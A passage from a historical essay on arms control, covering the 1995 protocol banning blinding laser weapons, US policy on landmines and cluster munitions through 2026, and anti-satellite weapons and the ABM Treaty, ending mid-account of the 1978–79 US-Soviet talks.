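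The much larger figures of $250 million, from Arkin, and $275 million, from Human Rights Watch, are for the whole planned programme. They are plausible, since 2,500 weapons at $85,000 to $100,000 each would cost $213 million to $250 million. An earlier estimate of $80 million would be only $32,000 per weapon, so it was probably out of date or covered fewer weapons. The highest figure, more than $400 million, is an estimate of American spending on all tactical laser weapons over about twenty years.

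Arkin described the contract as $12 million for twenty weapons, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. The Army had talked in September of making at least twenty, so he may have counted only a guaranteed first batch of a larger order, but this is a guess. By any of these figures the LCMS was a small programme, and the Army had not yet built its training or tactics around it.

### Protocol IV, clause by clause

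The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995 and spent four half-day sessions on lasers. It had been unclear whether China would support a protocol, but its delegate said at the first session that he was ready to negotiate. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, although the landmine talks, its main business, had ended in deadlock.

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the unenhanced eye permanently, whether that is their only purpose in combat or one of several. The core of the prohibition came from Perry's policy. Delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose, and Britain preferred "primarily". The Americans said it covered weapons for which blinding was only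 one function, and the ICRC persuaded delegates to write that meaning into the text. The American delegation also supplied the definition of unenhanced vision as the naked eye or the eye with glasses or contact lenses.

The same article forbids members to transfer such weapons to any state or other group. Austria had argued that a member might otherwise sell the weapon to a country that had not joined and was free to use it. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four opposed this because a production ban would need verification, which they had no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that checking factories would require intrusive inspections.

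Article 2 was the most disputed. The January draft would have prohibited using laser beams against people's eyesight "as a method of warfare", whatever the weapon's purpose. The United States and Britain objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face a war crimes charge. Britain said it would have to restrict its ordinary use of lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. German delegates replied that governments should worry more about their soldiers becoming victims. Germany suggested a ban on *ordering* the use of lasers to blind, but China thought this too weak because it would not cover a soldier who acted on his own.

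A small group agreed on the wording on the evening of 3 October and presented it as the only possible compromise. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people when they use lasers, including by training their forces. The duty therefore falls on governments, not individual soldiers, and the protocol does not explicitly forbid deliberate blinding.

Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". The group added those last words on the same evening, apparently so that some delegations could accept Article 2. Campaigners in Vienna protested that exempting such lasers amounted to not regulating blinding weapons. Doswald-Beck reads the clause more narrowly. If a laser hits a camera and also catches someone standing nearby, the injury is incidental. But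 a beam aimed at binoculars leaves them undamaged and blinds the person holding them, so she argues that this injury cannot be called incidental. Her reading makes better sense of the protocol as a whole, though a government that wanted to keep such a laser could still cite the wording.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of vision, and equates serious disability with eyesight worse than 20/200, measured using both eyes. A person at that limit has to be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees at 200. The United States had proposed a limit of 20/400, which would have counted fewer injuries as blindness. John Marshall, a specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, told delegates that neither figure suited laser injuries. The scale measures blurring, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number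 anyway, and one said its weapons designers needed it. Because the test uses both eyes, a soldier blinded in only one apparently falls outside the definition.

The protocol does not ban research, development, production or stockpiling, and it has no inspections. Austria proposed an article, with India's support, that would have required members to consult each other about suspected problems, but delegates never took it up. A state could lawfully build and store blinding lasers, as the parties to the Geneva Protocol did with gas.

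American officials soon disagreed about how much the text prohibited. In November 1995 an Army lawyer, W. Hays Parks, wrote that the negotiators had made it illegal to blind enemy soldiers with lasers in large numbers, but not to blind an individual soldier. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans complained to Perry that this interpretation would make the protocol meaningless. Perry rejected the Army's reading in May 1996 and said that the department did not intend to spend money on weapons it was prohibited from using. The United States also promised that month to observe the ban at all times, not only in wars between states.

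### Why the United States changed its mind

The Pentagon said it cancelled the laser because the weapon had little value and was so heavy that the soldier carrying it could carry nothing else. That explanation is believable. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the laser programmes and concluded that the weapons would add little on a battlefield full of long-range guided missiles. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and the person firing it can't easily tell whether it has hit anything. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding.

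But soldiers who tested the LCMS in the summer of 1994 had already complained about its weight, and the Army still signed a contract a year later. Low military value explains why Perry could give up the weapon with little loss, but not why he did so in autumn 1995.

Campaigners have a better claim to have influenced the timing. The Pentagon began its review after the Human Rights Watch report, and the new policy followed the congressional letter by a month. Lodal mentioned moral discomfort and the lack of a military requirement in the same sentence, and Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of war. Doswald-Beck and Peters worked for organisations that campaigned for the ban, so they may overstate the campaign's influence, but Arkin also describes an "intense and often emotional debate" inside the Pentagon that summer. The campaign was small compared with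 the one against landmines, which had far more public support. It probably succeeded because the weapon had so few defenders outside the Army.

The ZM-87 gave American officials a self-interested reason to agree. American troops relied heavily on night-vision equipment, binoculars and laser rangefinders, and the Marine Corps warned that an enemy with cheap lasers could deny them "the ability to look directly toward the enemy." Small lasers are also easy to copy and sell. When the Pentagon announced the cancellation, its spokesman said there was a chance to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon. In the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), Clinton told the Senate that American forces did not need blinding lasers and that the United States wanted to keep them from emerging.

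Fear of enemy lasers long predated the reversal, however, and had previously led the United States to build its own. American intelligence had reported Soviet interest in the late 1970s, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger condemned possible Soviet blinding weapons in the 1980s. In 1989 the two governments agreed not to endanger each other's forces with lasers in peacetime, but American crews reported four incidents involving Soviet ships that autumn, before the agreement took effect. In 1995 the Marine Corps still responded to the threat by requesting a laser weapon. The Chinese sale may have been decisive because it showed that the weapon was about to reach many buyers. No public record shows that Perry gave the sale particular weight, and Doswald-Beck says its main effect was to convince ministries in many countries that the danger was real.

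The United States gave up blinding lasers, which its civilian leaders did not want, and shaped the protocol to protect rangefinders, target designators and other lasers that help weapons hit their targets, where its lead was much larger. The idea that it was freezing a lead fits poorly, since it kept no blinding lasers for itself and had no way to check whether Russia or China was still developing them.

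Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. The 1899 declaration on gas shells arguably did this earlier, since no army then had a working gas shell. Lasers may also have been used before the ban. The American military's medical intelligence centre thought it "highly probable" that they had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war, though rangefinders could have caused some of those injuries. Still, no army depended on blinding lasers, which made them easier to ban than landmines.

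### Ratification, dazzlers and newer lasers

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. Clinton had sent it to the Senate in January 1997, but senators did not approve it until September 2008, and the United States ratified it in January 2009. For more than thirteen years after the protocol's adoption in 1995, the United States complied with a treaty it had largely written but had not joined. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008), the Defense Department said it had no plans or desire to develop or use blinding lasers. The committee acknowledged that the country lost credibility by not joining treaties it had championed. The Senate attached an understanding that a commander's decisions under Article 2 may be judged only by the information reasonably available at the time.

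Membership grew from 89 states in 2008 to 111 in March 2025, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The members include the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Israel. Iran and North Korea are not parties to the CCW itself. Norinco appears to have taken the ZM-87 off the market soon after the Vienna conference.

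Armies turned instead to dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people only briefly. In July 1998 Human Rights Watch warned that these might be blinding weapons in disguise, and said the Pentagon seemed to be adapting some of its earlier projects, including the LCMS, into dazzlers. American troops later used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq to warn drivers who came too close. According to the committee's report, dazzlers are lawful because they were not designed to cause permanent blindness.

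The ICRC's experts had thought a safe dazzler nearly impossible, because the same beam is more dangerous at short range. Designers have tried to solve this by making the laser measure distance. In 2018 the manufacturer B.E. Meyers announced that the Marine Corps would buy 1,653 dazzlers that detect a person near the beam and lower their power automatically. If they work as advertised, they address much of the experts' objection, though a government could still build a laser without the safeguard and call it a dazzler.

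Governments have accused each other of harmful laser use since 1995, but there is no well-documented case of a member permanently blinding soldiers with a weapon made for that purpose. In October 1998 a laser caused minor injuries to two crew members of an American helicopter over Bosnia. The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998) described no definitive source. In 2018 the Pentagon accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. China denied it. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had used a laser to temporarily blind some of its sailors. Neither accusation against China alleged a breach of Article 1, which covers only permanent blindness, and the protocol applies in armed conflict, not in peacetime confrontations at sea.

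The newest laser weapons are much more powerful and are designed to burn through equipment. In September 2025 China paraded the LY-1, a large laser for defending ships against drones and missiles, and the United States, Britain and Israel have developed lasers for similar work. Such a beam could blind a pilot or a sailor in its path, but Article 1 doesn't prohibit these weapons because they aren't designed to blind people. Article 2 still requires members to take precautions. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) compares China's position with that of Indonesia, which has not joined the protocol. Under the CCW's rules, China would have no obligations to Indonesian sailors under the protocol in a war unless Indonesia accepted and applied it too.

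## Landmines and cluster munitions, 1996 to 2026

After the deadlock over landmines in Vienna in 1995, the CCW's members agreed in May 1996 to new restrictions on mines but no ban. Governments that wanted a ban wrote one outside the CCW the next year, and a similar group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States joined neither treaty. It hardly used either weapon for about two decades, but its policy has become more permissive since 2023.

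### Landmines and the first breakaway treaty

The 1996 rules let armies keep using anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. The mines must be detectable, and those scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves after a set time. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Delegates negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority adopt it, so no single government could block it.

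In 1994, President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, and *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) describes him as an early champion of a treaty. But his delegation came to Oslo late and with conditions. It wanted to keep mines in South Korea to slow a North Korean invasion. It also wanted to exempt the self-destructing anti-personnel mines that American forces scatter among anti-tank mines to keep enemy soldiers from clearing a path. Finally, it asked for an easier way to withdraw from the treaty for a country whose supreme interests were at stake.

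The conference refused, and on 17 September Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. Without the veto they had held in Vienna, American delegates could only threaten to stay away, and the other governments preferred a ban without exceptions. In December, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines. It took effect in March 1999.

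### Bomblets and duds

A cluster munition opens in mid-air and scatters from a few dozen to hundreds of explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Many bomblets have a simple mechanical fuze. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022), the bomblet's spin arms the fuze, which sets off the explosive on impact or after a delay. Armies value the weapon because one round can hit many targets, such as a column of vehicles or soldiers spread over a field, so a small force can take on a larger one.

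The dud rate is the share of bomblets that fail to explode. A bomblet may fail because it lands in mud, catches in a tree or strikes the ground at the wrong angle, and it can then kill whoever disturbs it years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) reports that some manufacturers claim dud rates of 2% to 5%, while clearance specialists have often found 10% to 30%.

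The American M270 launcher fires twelve rockets in less than a minute. One type, the M26, holds 644 bomblets, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), so a full salvo scatters 7,728. A dud rate of 2% would leave about 155 of them unexploded, and a rate of 30% would leave about 2,320.

Manufacturers and clearance teams probably disagree about dud rates partly because they collect data in different places. Manufacturers test new ammunition in good conditions, while armies fire old ammunition into mud and woods. Clearance teams go where people have reported duds, which may push their figures up.

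### From Lebanon to Dublin

The United States dropped cluster bombs on Southeast Asia in the 1960s and 1970s. The Red Cross estimates that they left between 9 and 27 million unexploded bomblets in Laos alone, where they have killed or injured more than 10,000 civilians. NATO used cluster bombs over Yugoslavia in 1999. American and British forces fired almost 13,000 cluster munitions, containing about 2 million bomblets, in the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

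Israel's war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006 drew much wider criticism. Israeli forces fired most of their cluster munitions in the last three days, after the United Nations had arranged a ceasefire, and left almost a million duds in southern Lebanon. The Center for International Policy counts more than four million duds, but the UN estimated at the time that Israel had fired about four million submunitions in total. If the estimates of one million duds and four million fired are right, roughly a quarter failed to explode.

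Norway opened talks outside the CCW in Oslo in February 2007, where 46 governments agreed to conclude a ban by the end of 2008. They met again in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and Egypt took no part. In December, 94 states signed, including 18 NATO members, and the convention took effect in August 2010.

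Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions may not use, develop, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. They must destroy their stocks within eight years and clear their land within ten, but can ask for extensions. The definition leaves out a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy or deactivate it if it fails. France and Germany had artillery shells that release two target-seeking submunitions, so they could join and keep them. As in other cases, states shaped the limits to spare their own weapons, but here those states were allies of the leading power.

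Britain changed its position the most. It had used cluster munitions in Iraq and helped to block the CCW talks, and its defence ministry hoped to keep two newer types. Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up both on 28 May 2008, in the last days of the Dublin conference. Every other militarily important member state was about to accept the ban, and campaigners had made the weapon hard to defend at home. The United States, which did not attend the conference, faced no comparable pressure.

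### The clause on joint operations

The convention forbids members to help anyone do what it prohibits, which was a serious problem for allies of the United States. A Canadian officer in a joint headquarters might direct an American aircraft to a target without knowing what it carried, and early drafts could have exposed him to prosecution if it dropped cluster bombs. American officials warned that such terms would disrupt NATO operations and keep their forces from helping with peacekeeping and disaster relief.

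Britain, Canada, Australia and other allies therefore insisted on Article 21, which lets members take part in military operations with non-members that may use cluster munitions. A member may not use them itself, or expressly ask for them when the choice of weapon is entirely its own. So the Canadian officer may call for an air strike, but he may not ask for a cluster bomb if the choice is his alone. The article also requires members to encourage other states to join and to do their best to discourage them from using the weapon.

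Article 21 let the United States keep both its cluster munitions and its allies' cooperation. It also probably kept several of those allies in the treaty, since few would have risked their alliance with the United States for it. But the text is unclear on whether a member may let a non-member store cluster munitions on its territory or ship them through it, which became important when the United States began to arm Ukraine.

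### The one per cent pledge

On 19 June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, Defense Secretary Robert Gates issued an alternative US policy. From 2019, US forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, and no commander could waive the rule. Until then, a senior commander had to approve the use of any that did not meet this standard. The policy still described cluster munitions as "legitimate weapons with clear military utility". That April, a State Department official had said that they made up as much as half of the artillery and rocket fire supporting some units, and that American forces could not fight without at least the option of using them.

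At the 1% standard, the twelve-rocket salvo would leave 77 duds. But almost nothing in the American stockpile met the standard, so Human Rights Watch (2017) describes the policy as requiring the United States to withdraw all but a tiny fraction of it by the end of 2018. On paper, the pledge would have made the United States give up nearly as much of its stockpile as joining the convention, but the deadline was ten years away, when another president would be in office.

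Congress acted faster, and since 2009 its yearly spending laws have barred the sale or transfer of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1% and required buyers to agree not to use them where civilians are known to be present.

The United States then tried to turn a weaker rule into international law. In 2008, 2009 and 2011, a CCW group of experts negotiated a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that failed its safety standard for a transition period of up to twelve years. The talks collapsed at the November 2011 review conference. About fifty governments, most of them members of the 2008 convention, objected that the protocol would give legal cover to weapons the convention had just outlawed. American officials replied that it would bind the countries holding most of the world's stocks, none of which was going to join the convention.

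The objectors do not seem to have given up much. The cluster shells and rockets that Turkey built under American licence from 1987, and a large part of the newer Soviet stock, would have escaped the 1980 cut-off. But a protocol would have set a date for the rest, and without it Russia and China accepted no limit on the dud rates of their cluster munitions. On the day the conference ended, the Obama administration announced that it would keep to Gates's policy.

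American production of cluster munitions ended in stages. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a guided rocket whose bomblets had a dud rate of up to 5%, and it has since bought a version with a single fragmenting warhead. Textron, the last American maker, kept selling an air-dropped weapon that met the 1% standard. Its customers included Saudi Arabia, which used the weapon in Yemen. In May 2016 the Obama administration held up further deliveries to Saudi Arabia, and that August Textron said it would end production, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting foreign sales approved.

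Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the 1% rule thirteen months before it was due to take effect. His memo of 30 November 2017 let commanders use older cluster munitions in extreme situations and kept those weapons in the arsenal, with no deadline, until enough better ones were available. He said that budgets had paid for too few replacements and that adversaries had developed ways of keeping American forces at a distance. He and the admiral commanding in the Pacific also argued that the United States needed the weapons for a possible war with North Korea. The memo kept one part of the 2008 policy, a rule that the department would buy only cluster munitions that met the 1% standard or had advanced safety features.

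### Twenty years of little use

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change the conduct of powers that refuse to join it. The landmine ban is one of his main cases. In his view, a ban that most states accept marks the weapon as illegitimate, so using it damages even a non-member's reputation.

The American record up to 2022 looks like good evidence for him. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2020), part of a series that campaign groups publish, finds that American forces last used cluster munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, apart from one attack in Yemen in 2009. They used anti-personnel mines once after 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States made no new mines, gave none away, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

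Military circumstances could explain why the United States left its cluster munitions in storage, even without a stigma. From 2003 American forces mostly fought insurgents, who rarely gathered in large enough numbers to make cluster munitions worth firing. Duds and mines would have endangered the patrols that had to walk the same ground. The Pentagon had also spent heavily on guided weapons that could do much of the same job with one warhead.

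The United States changed its landmine policy three times between 2014 and 2022, but its conduct stayed the same. In 2014 President Obama limited anti-personnel mines to the defence of Korea. President Trump lifted the restriction in January 2020, as the Stimson Center recounts, and President Biden restored it in June 2022. American forces laid no anti-personnel mines in the two and a half years when policy allowed them anywhere, so their restraint did not depend on the policy. It may have come from stigma or from lack of need, and this episode doesn't show which.

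Textron's exit is better evidence for Bower's argument. The company's weapon worked, had foreign buyers, and met the Pentagon's safety standard. Falling orders would have hurt any product, but these orders fell partly because of political opposition to the sales.

### Cluster shells for Ukraine

The war in Ukraine was a large conventional war in which cluster munitions were useful, something the earlier years had lacked. Russia used them from the first days of its invasion in February 2022, and American officials later estimated that it fired tens of millions of bomblets in the first year. Ukraine used cluster munitions too, and asked the United States for more.

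On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells, American and allied factories could not make enough, and the United States had hundreds of thousands of cluster rounds in storage. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the chosen shells had a dud rate below 2.35% in five tests between 1998 and 2020. That was still more than the law allowed, so the administration used a clause with an undemanding test, which lets a president provide aid regardless of other laws if he finds it "important to the security interests of the United States". Six days later the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against an amendment to stop the transfers.

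In October 2023 Ukraine fired American ballistic missiles with cluster warheads at two airfields and reportedly destroyed nine helicopters. Human Rights Watch counts at least seven American transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine up to October 2024, and the Congressional Research Service lists three more notifications to Congress in November and December. In late 2024 Biden also sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines, ending a 32-year pause in American exports of them, according to the regularly updated policy page of FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group.

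The weapon's low military value explains American restraint better than the treaties do, since the restraint lasted as long as the weapon was of little use to the United States or its partners. If the treaties had bound the United States firmly, the transfers should not have happened, but they went ahead within seventeen months of the invasion.

Officials still treated the shells differently from ordinary ammunition. They obtained written promises from Ukraine that it would not fire them into towns full of civilians, would record where they fell and would clear them after the war. They kept the first missile deliveries secret and did not disclose how many cluster munitions they sent. In 2022 the American ambassador to the United Nations had told Russia that such weapons had "no place on the battlefield". The promises and the secrecy suggest that the government feared embarrassment. Stigma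 seems to have made the transfers politically harder without coming close to preventing them.

Members of the convention responded mildly. Spain objected, but Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain supported the decision or avoided criticising it, although Article 21 obliges them to discourage use. Germany had a harder problem because some of the shells came from an American base on its soil. The Center for International Policy holds that Germany broke the convention by letting them through, while Common Dreams (2024), carrying a Human Rights Watch statement, treats the question as unsettled. Article 21 is a weak defence for Germany because it covers joint military operations, and Germany was not fighting in Ukraine.

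### Members leave

The treaties have held much better among their members. Mines Action Canada (2026), announcing the findings of the yearly *Cluster Munition Monitor*, reports no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any state after it joined. Forty-two members have destroyed their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions and 179 million bomblets. Many of these countries would never have used the weapons in a war, but Britain, France and Germany had bought theirs for a war with Russia.

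Lithuania was the first country to reconsider its membership of the cluster munitions convention, and its parliament voted to leave in July 2024. The defence minister told members it would be a mistake for a country preparing to defend itself to announce which weapons it would not use. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention.

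The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it. All five gave notice in 2025. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect that December, and Finland's and Poland's early in 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty allows no suspension. In 1997, American negotiators had asked for an easier exit for situations like Ukraine's.

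All five departing states border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, and all five gave the Russian invasion as their reason. The United States had just sent Ukraine both weapons, which may have made leaving easier, but this looks secondary. Norway also borders Russia and decided in 2025 to stay. The exits expose a weakness that Bower's argument does not remove. A ban without the great powers requires small members to give up a weapon that a dangerous neighbour keeps, and stigma would protect them less than mines if that neighbour invaded. Still, all five governments gave formal notice and waited six months instead of quietly stocking mines.

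### American policy in 2026

On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's landmine policy. His memo (Department of War, 2025) removes geographic limits on mine use and lets regional commanders authorise mines in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances. It also halts the destruction of old mines unless they are unsafe or don't work. Its interim rules apply until he signs a permanent policy, which he asked his staff to draft within 90 days.

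American forces may still use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. This limit is stricter than the CCW rules, which the United States accepts, but the Mine Ban Treaty forbids these mines too. Clinton's negotiators tried to exempt such mines from the treaty in Oslo. In July 2026 the Army was testing an autonomous version of its Volcano dispenser, which can lay up to 960 mines over 32 acres (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*).

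The United States has also started to buy cluster munitions again. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new 155-millimetre shell, the XM1208. The press found out only in February 2026. Early reports valued the deal at $210 million or more, and the Center for International Policy puts the contract's ceiling at $829.1 million. In December the Army began looking for American firms that could make 30,000 shells a year. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last manufacturer had stopped production, so the American order revived the industry there.

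The XM1208 carries nine bomblets, while the shells sent to Ukraine carry 72 or 88. Each bomblet bursts into about 1,200 tungsten fragments, which cover the area and cannot become duds. The 2008 convention would still ban the weapon. The convention's exemption covers weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but it also requires each one to seek out a single target, and these spray an area. Even so, thirty years of argument about duds have plainly influenced the design, and the rule on new purchases that Shanahan kept in 2017 requires new weapons to address the problem.

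In August 2026 the State Department also told Congress that it was prepared to let Turkey transfer older weapons to Ukraine, including 2,524 M26 rockets and 47,000 large artillery shells, according to the Congressional Record. Together with 70 missiles that Human Rights Watch also lists, these hold about 10.2 million bomblets. At the 2.35% dud rate that Kahl quoted for the 2023 shells, they would leave some 240,000 duds, and at 10% about a million. The higher figure is the safer guess because the shells are old, and the American army retired the guns that fire them in 1994. Congress did not formally object during its review period, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, and talks on the sale continued. One of the intermediaries is a company from Bulgaria, which belongs to the convention.

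Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. The United States abstained in 2019 on the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the convention, but in December 2025 it voted against, joined only by Russia, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). When Iran fired cluster warheads at Israel in 2026, the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the weapons "inherently indiscriminate". The Monitor's researchers could not verify reports that American or Israeli forces had used cluster munitions in Iran.

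## Anti-satellite weapons and missile defence in space, 1972 to 2026

The fragments of a destroyed satellite keep circling the earth and can hit anyone's satellites, including those of the country that destroyed it. The United States relies on satellites more than any other military power, so it has a strong interest in stopping others from shooting them down. But it also wants defences against missiles, and an interceptor that can stop a missile in space can usually hit a satellite too.

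### How to attack a satellite

A direct-ascent weapon is a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft that hits a satellite without going into orbit. A co-orbital weapon goes into orbit first, then manoeuvres towards its target to ram or shoot it. Non-destructive methods leave the satellite intact, such as jamming its radio signals, sending false ones, dazzling its cameras with a laser or breaking into the computers that control it. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), a survey of 13 countries, found that armies at war were using only non-destructive methods.

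Direct-ascent anti-satellite weapons and missile defences use almost the same rockets, sensors and guidance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* gives the rule of thumb that an interceptor can reach a height of about half its range, so one with a range of 2,000 kilometres could hit a satellite 1,000 kilometres up. Satellites are also easier targets than warheads, because they follow predictable paths and don't travel among decoys. But most early-warning satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, beyond the reach of nearly all interceptors.

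A ball of aluminium debris one centimetre across weighs about 1.4 grams, but if it hits a satellite at ten kilometres a second, it has as much energy as a small car moving at 35 kilometres an hour. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that more than 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimetre are in orbit. In low orbit, radars can track only pieces of roughly ten centimetres or more.

Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with direct-ascent missiles:

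| Year | Country | Approximate height | Trackable pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | United States | 555 km | 285 |
| 2007 | China | 865 km | more than 3,500 |
| 2008 | United States | 250 km | about 175 |
| 2019 | India | 280 km | about 130 |
| 2021 | Russia | 480 km | more than 1,500 |

Height largely determines how long the debris lasts. At 250 kilometres, air drags most fragments down within weeks, but at 865 kilometres many will stay up for decades. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. According to a US Space Force fact sheet in Erickson's *Latest "Space Threat Fact Sheet" & Annex from Headquarters Space Force Intelligence*, more than 2,700 pieces from China's 2007 test remain. The two counts may come from different dates, but together they suggest that the 2007 test caused nearly all of the debris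 still in orbit.

The attacker cannot steer this debris away from its own spacecraft. After Russia's 2021 test, the seven crew members of the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their capsules. In January 2022 a fragment from the same test passed within about 15 metres of a Chinese research satellite, according to Chinese state media.

### The ban on defences in space

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side to fixed launchers at two sites, which a later protocol cut to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. In Article V the United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. An agreed statement covered any future defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. The Office of Technology Assessment's *ASAT Arms Control* (1985),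 written for the US Congress, interprets it as banning such defences unless the two sides agreed to allow them.

Neither side gave up much by accepting the ban on space-based missile defences in 1972, because neither could build them. The treaty also prohibited interfering with the satellites that each side used to check compliance, but it did not prevent either side from building weapons that could attack them.

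On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers and interceptors in orbit. The treaty now restricted something the leading power wanted. In October 1985 his administration announced a new reading of the treaty, under which defences based on new physical principles could be developed and tested in space but not deployed. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the negotiating record and rejected this reading, and Congress refused to pay for tests that would break the older one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading in 1993.

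Reagan also refused to trade the programme away. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate their long-range missiles within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its work on space defences to the laboratory for that period, and Reagan would not accept this. By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on the programme without deploying a weapon in space. Reagan seems to have valued the technology's potential, which far exceeded what his engineers could build.

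President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Perkovich explains in *No Losers* that American officials wanted to be free to build defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Russia was complying at the time. The Soviet Union had earlier broken the treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia but had corrected the violation. Perkovich writes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has withdrawn from them.

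The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was lawful under the exit clause that Nixon's officials had insisted on, but it was still a defection, because Russia had accepted limits on its own defences in return. Cost and physics probably did more than the treaty to keep American weapons out of space. The Pentagon put its first new interceptors in silos in Alaska in 2004, and it deployed none in orbit for more than twenty years after leaving the treaty.

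### The talks of 1978 and 1979

The United States had started first on anti-satellite weapons and then fallen behind the Soviet Union. From 1963 it kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on Pacific islands, and it formally retired the last of them in 1975. They were of little practical use because a nuclear explosion in space could also damage other satellites. When the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, the radiation disabled or damaged at least six satellites, including Britain's first. The Soviet Union tested a non-nuclear co-orbital interceptor between 1968 and 1971, and again from 1976.

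President Carter responded to the second round of Soviet tests in March 1977 by suggesting that both sides give up anti-satellite weapons. That same month, the Pentagon announced that it was speeding up its military space programmes. Talks opened in Helsinki in June 1978. *Talks aim to curb killer satellites*, an NZPA-Reuter news report on the opening, noted that the United States was thought to trail in anti-satellite weapons and that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had asked Congress for $73 million to develop space warfare techniques. Further rounds of talks followed in Bern and Vienna.

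Carter's advisers wanted to keep electronic jamming. Their framework, in the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, would have banned using anti-satellite weapons and testing them in space. It would have allowed tests of jamming and banned jamming itself only in peacetime.

The two sides then disagreed about which satellites the agreement should protect. In about March 1979, Cyrus Vance reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Soviet negotiators wanted to exclude any American satellite that was really working for China, as well as "illegal" satellites, such as those that broadcast television directly into other countries. Vance suggested covering any satellite still used at least partly by the country that launched it, and adding a general reference to self-defence. He hoped for an agreement by the June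 summit. But that spring he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Moscow's wording on "hostile acts" would "totally undermine the agreement", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

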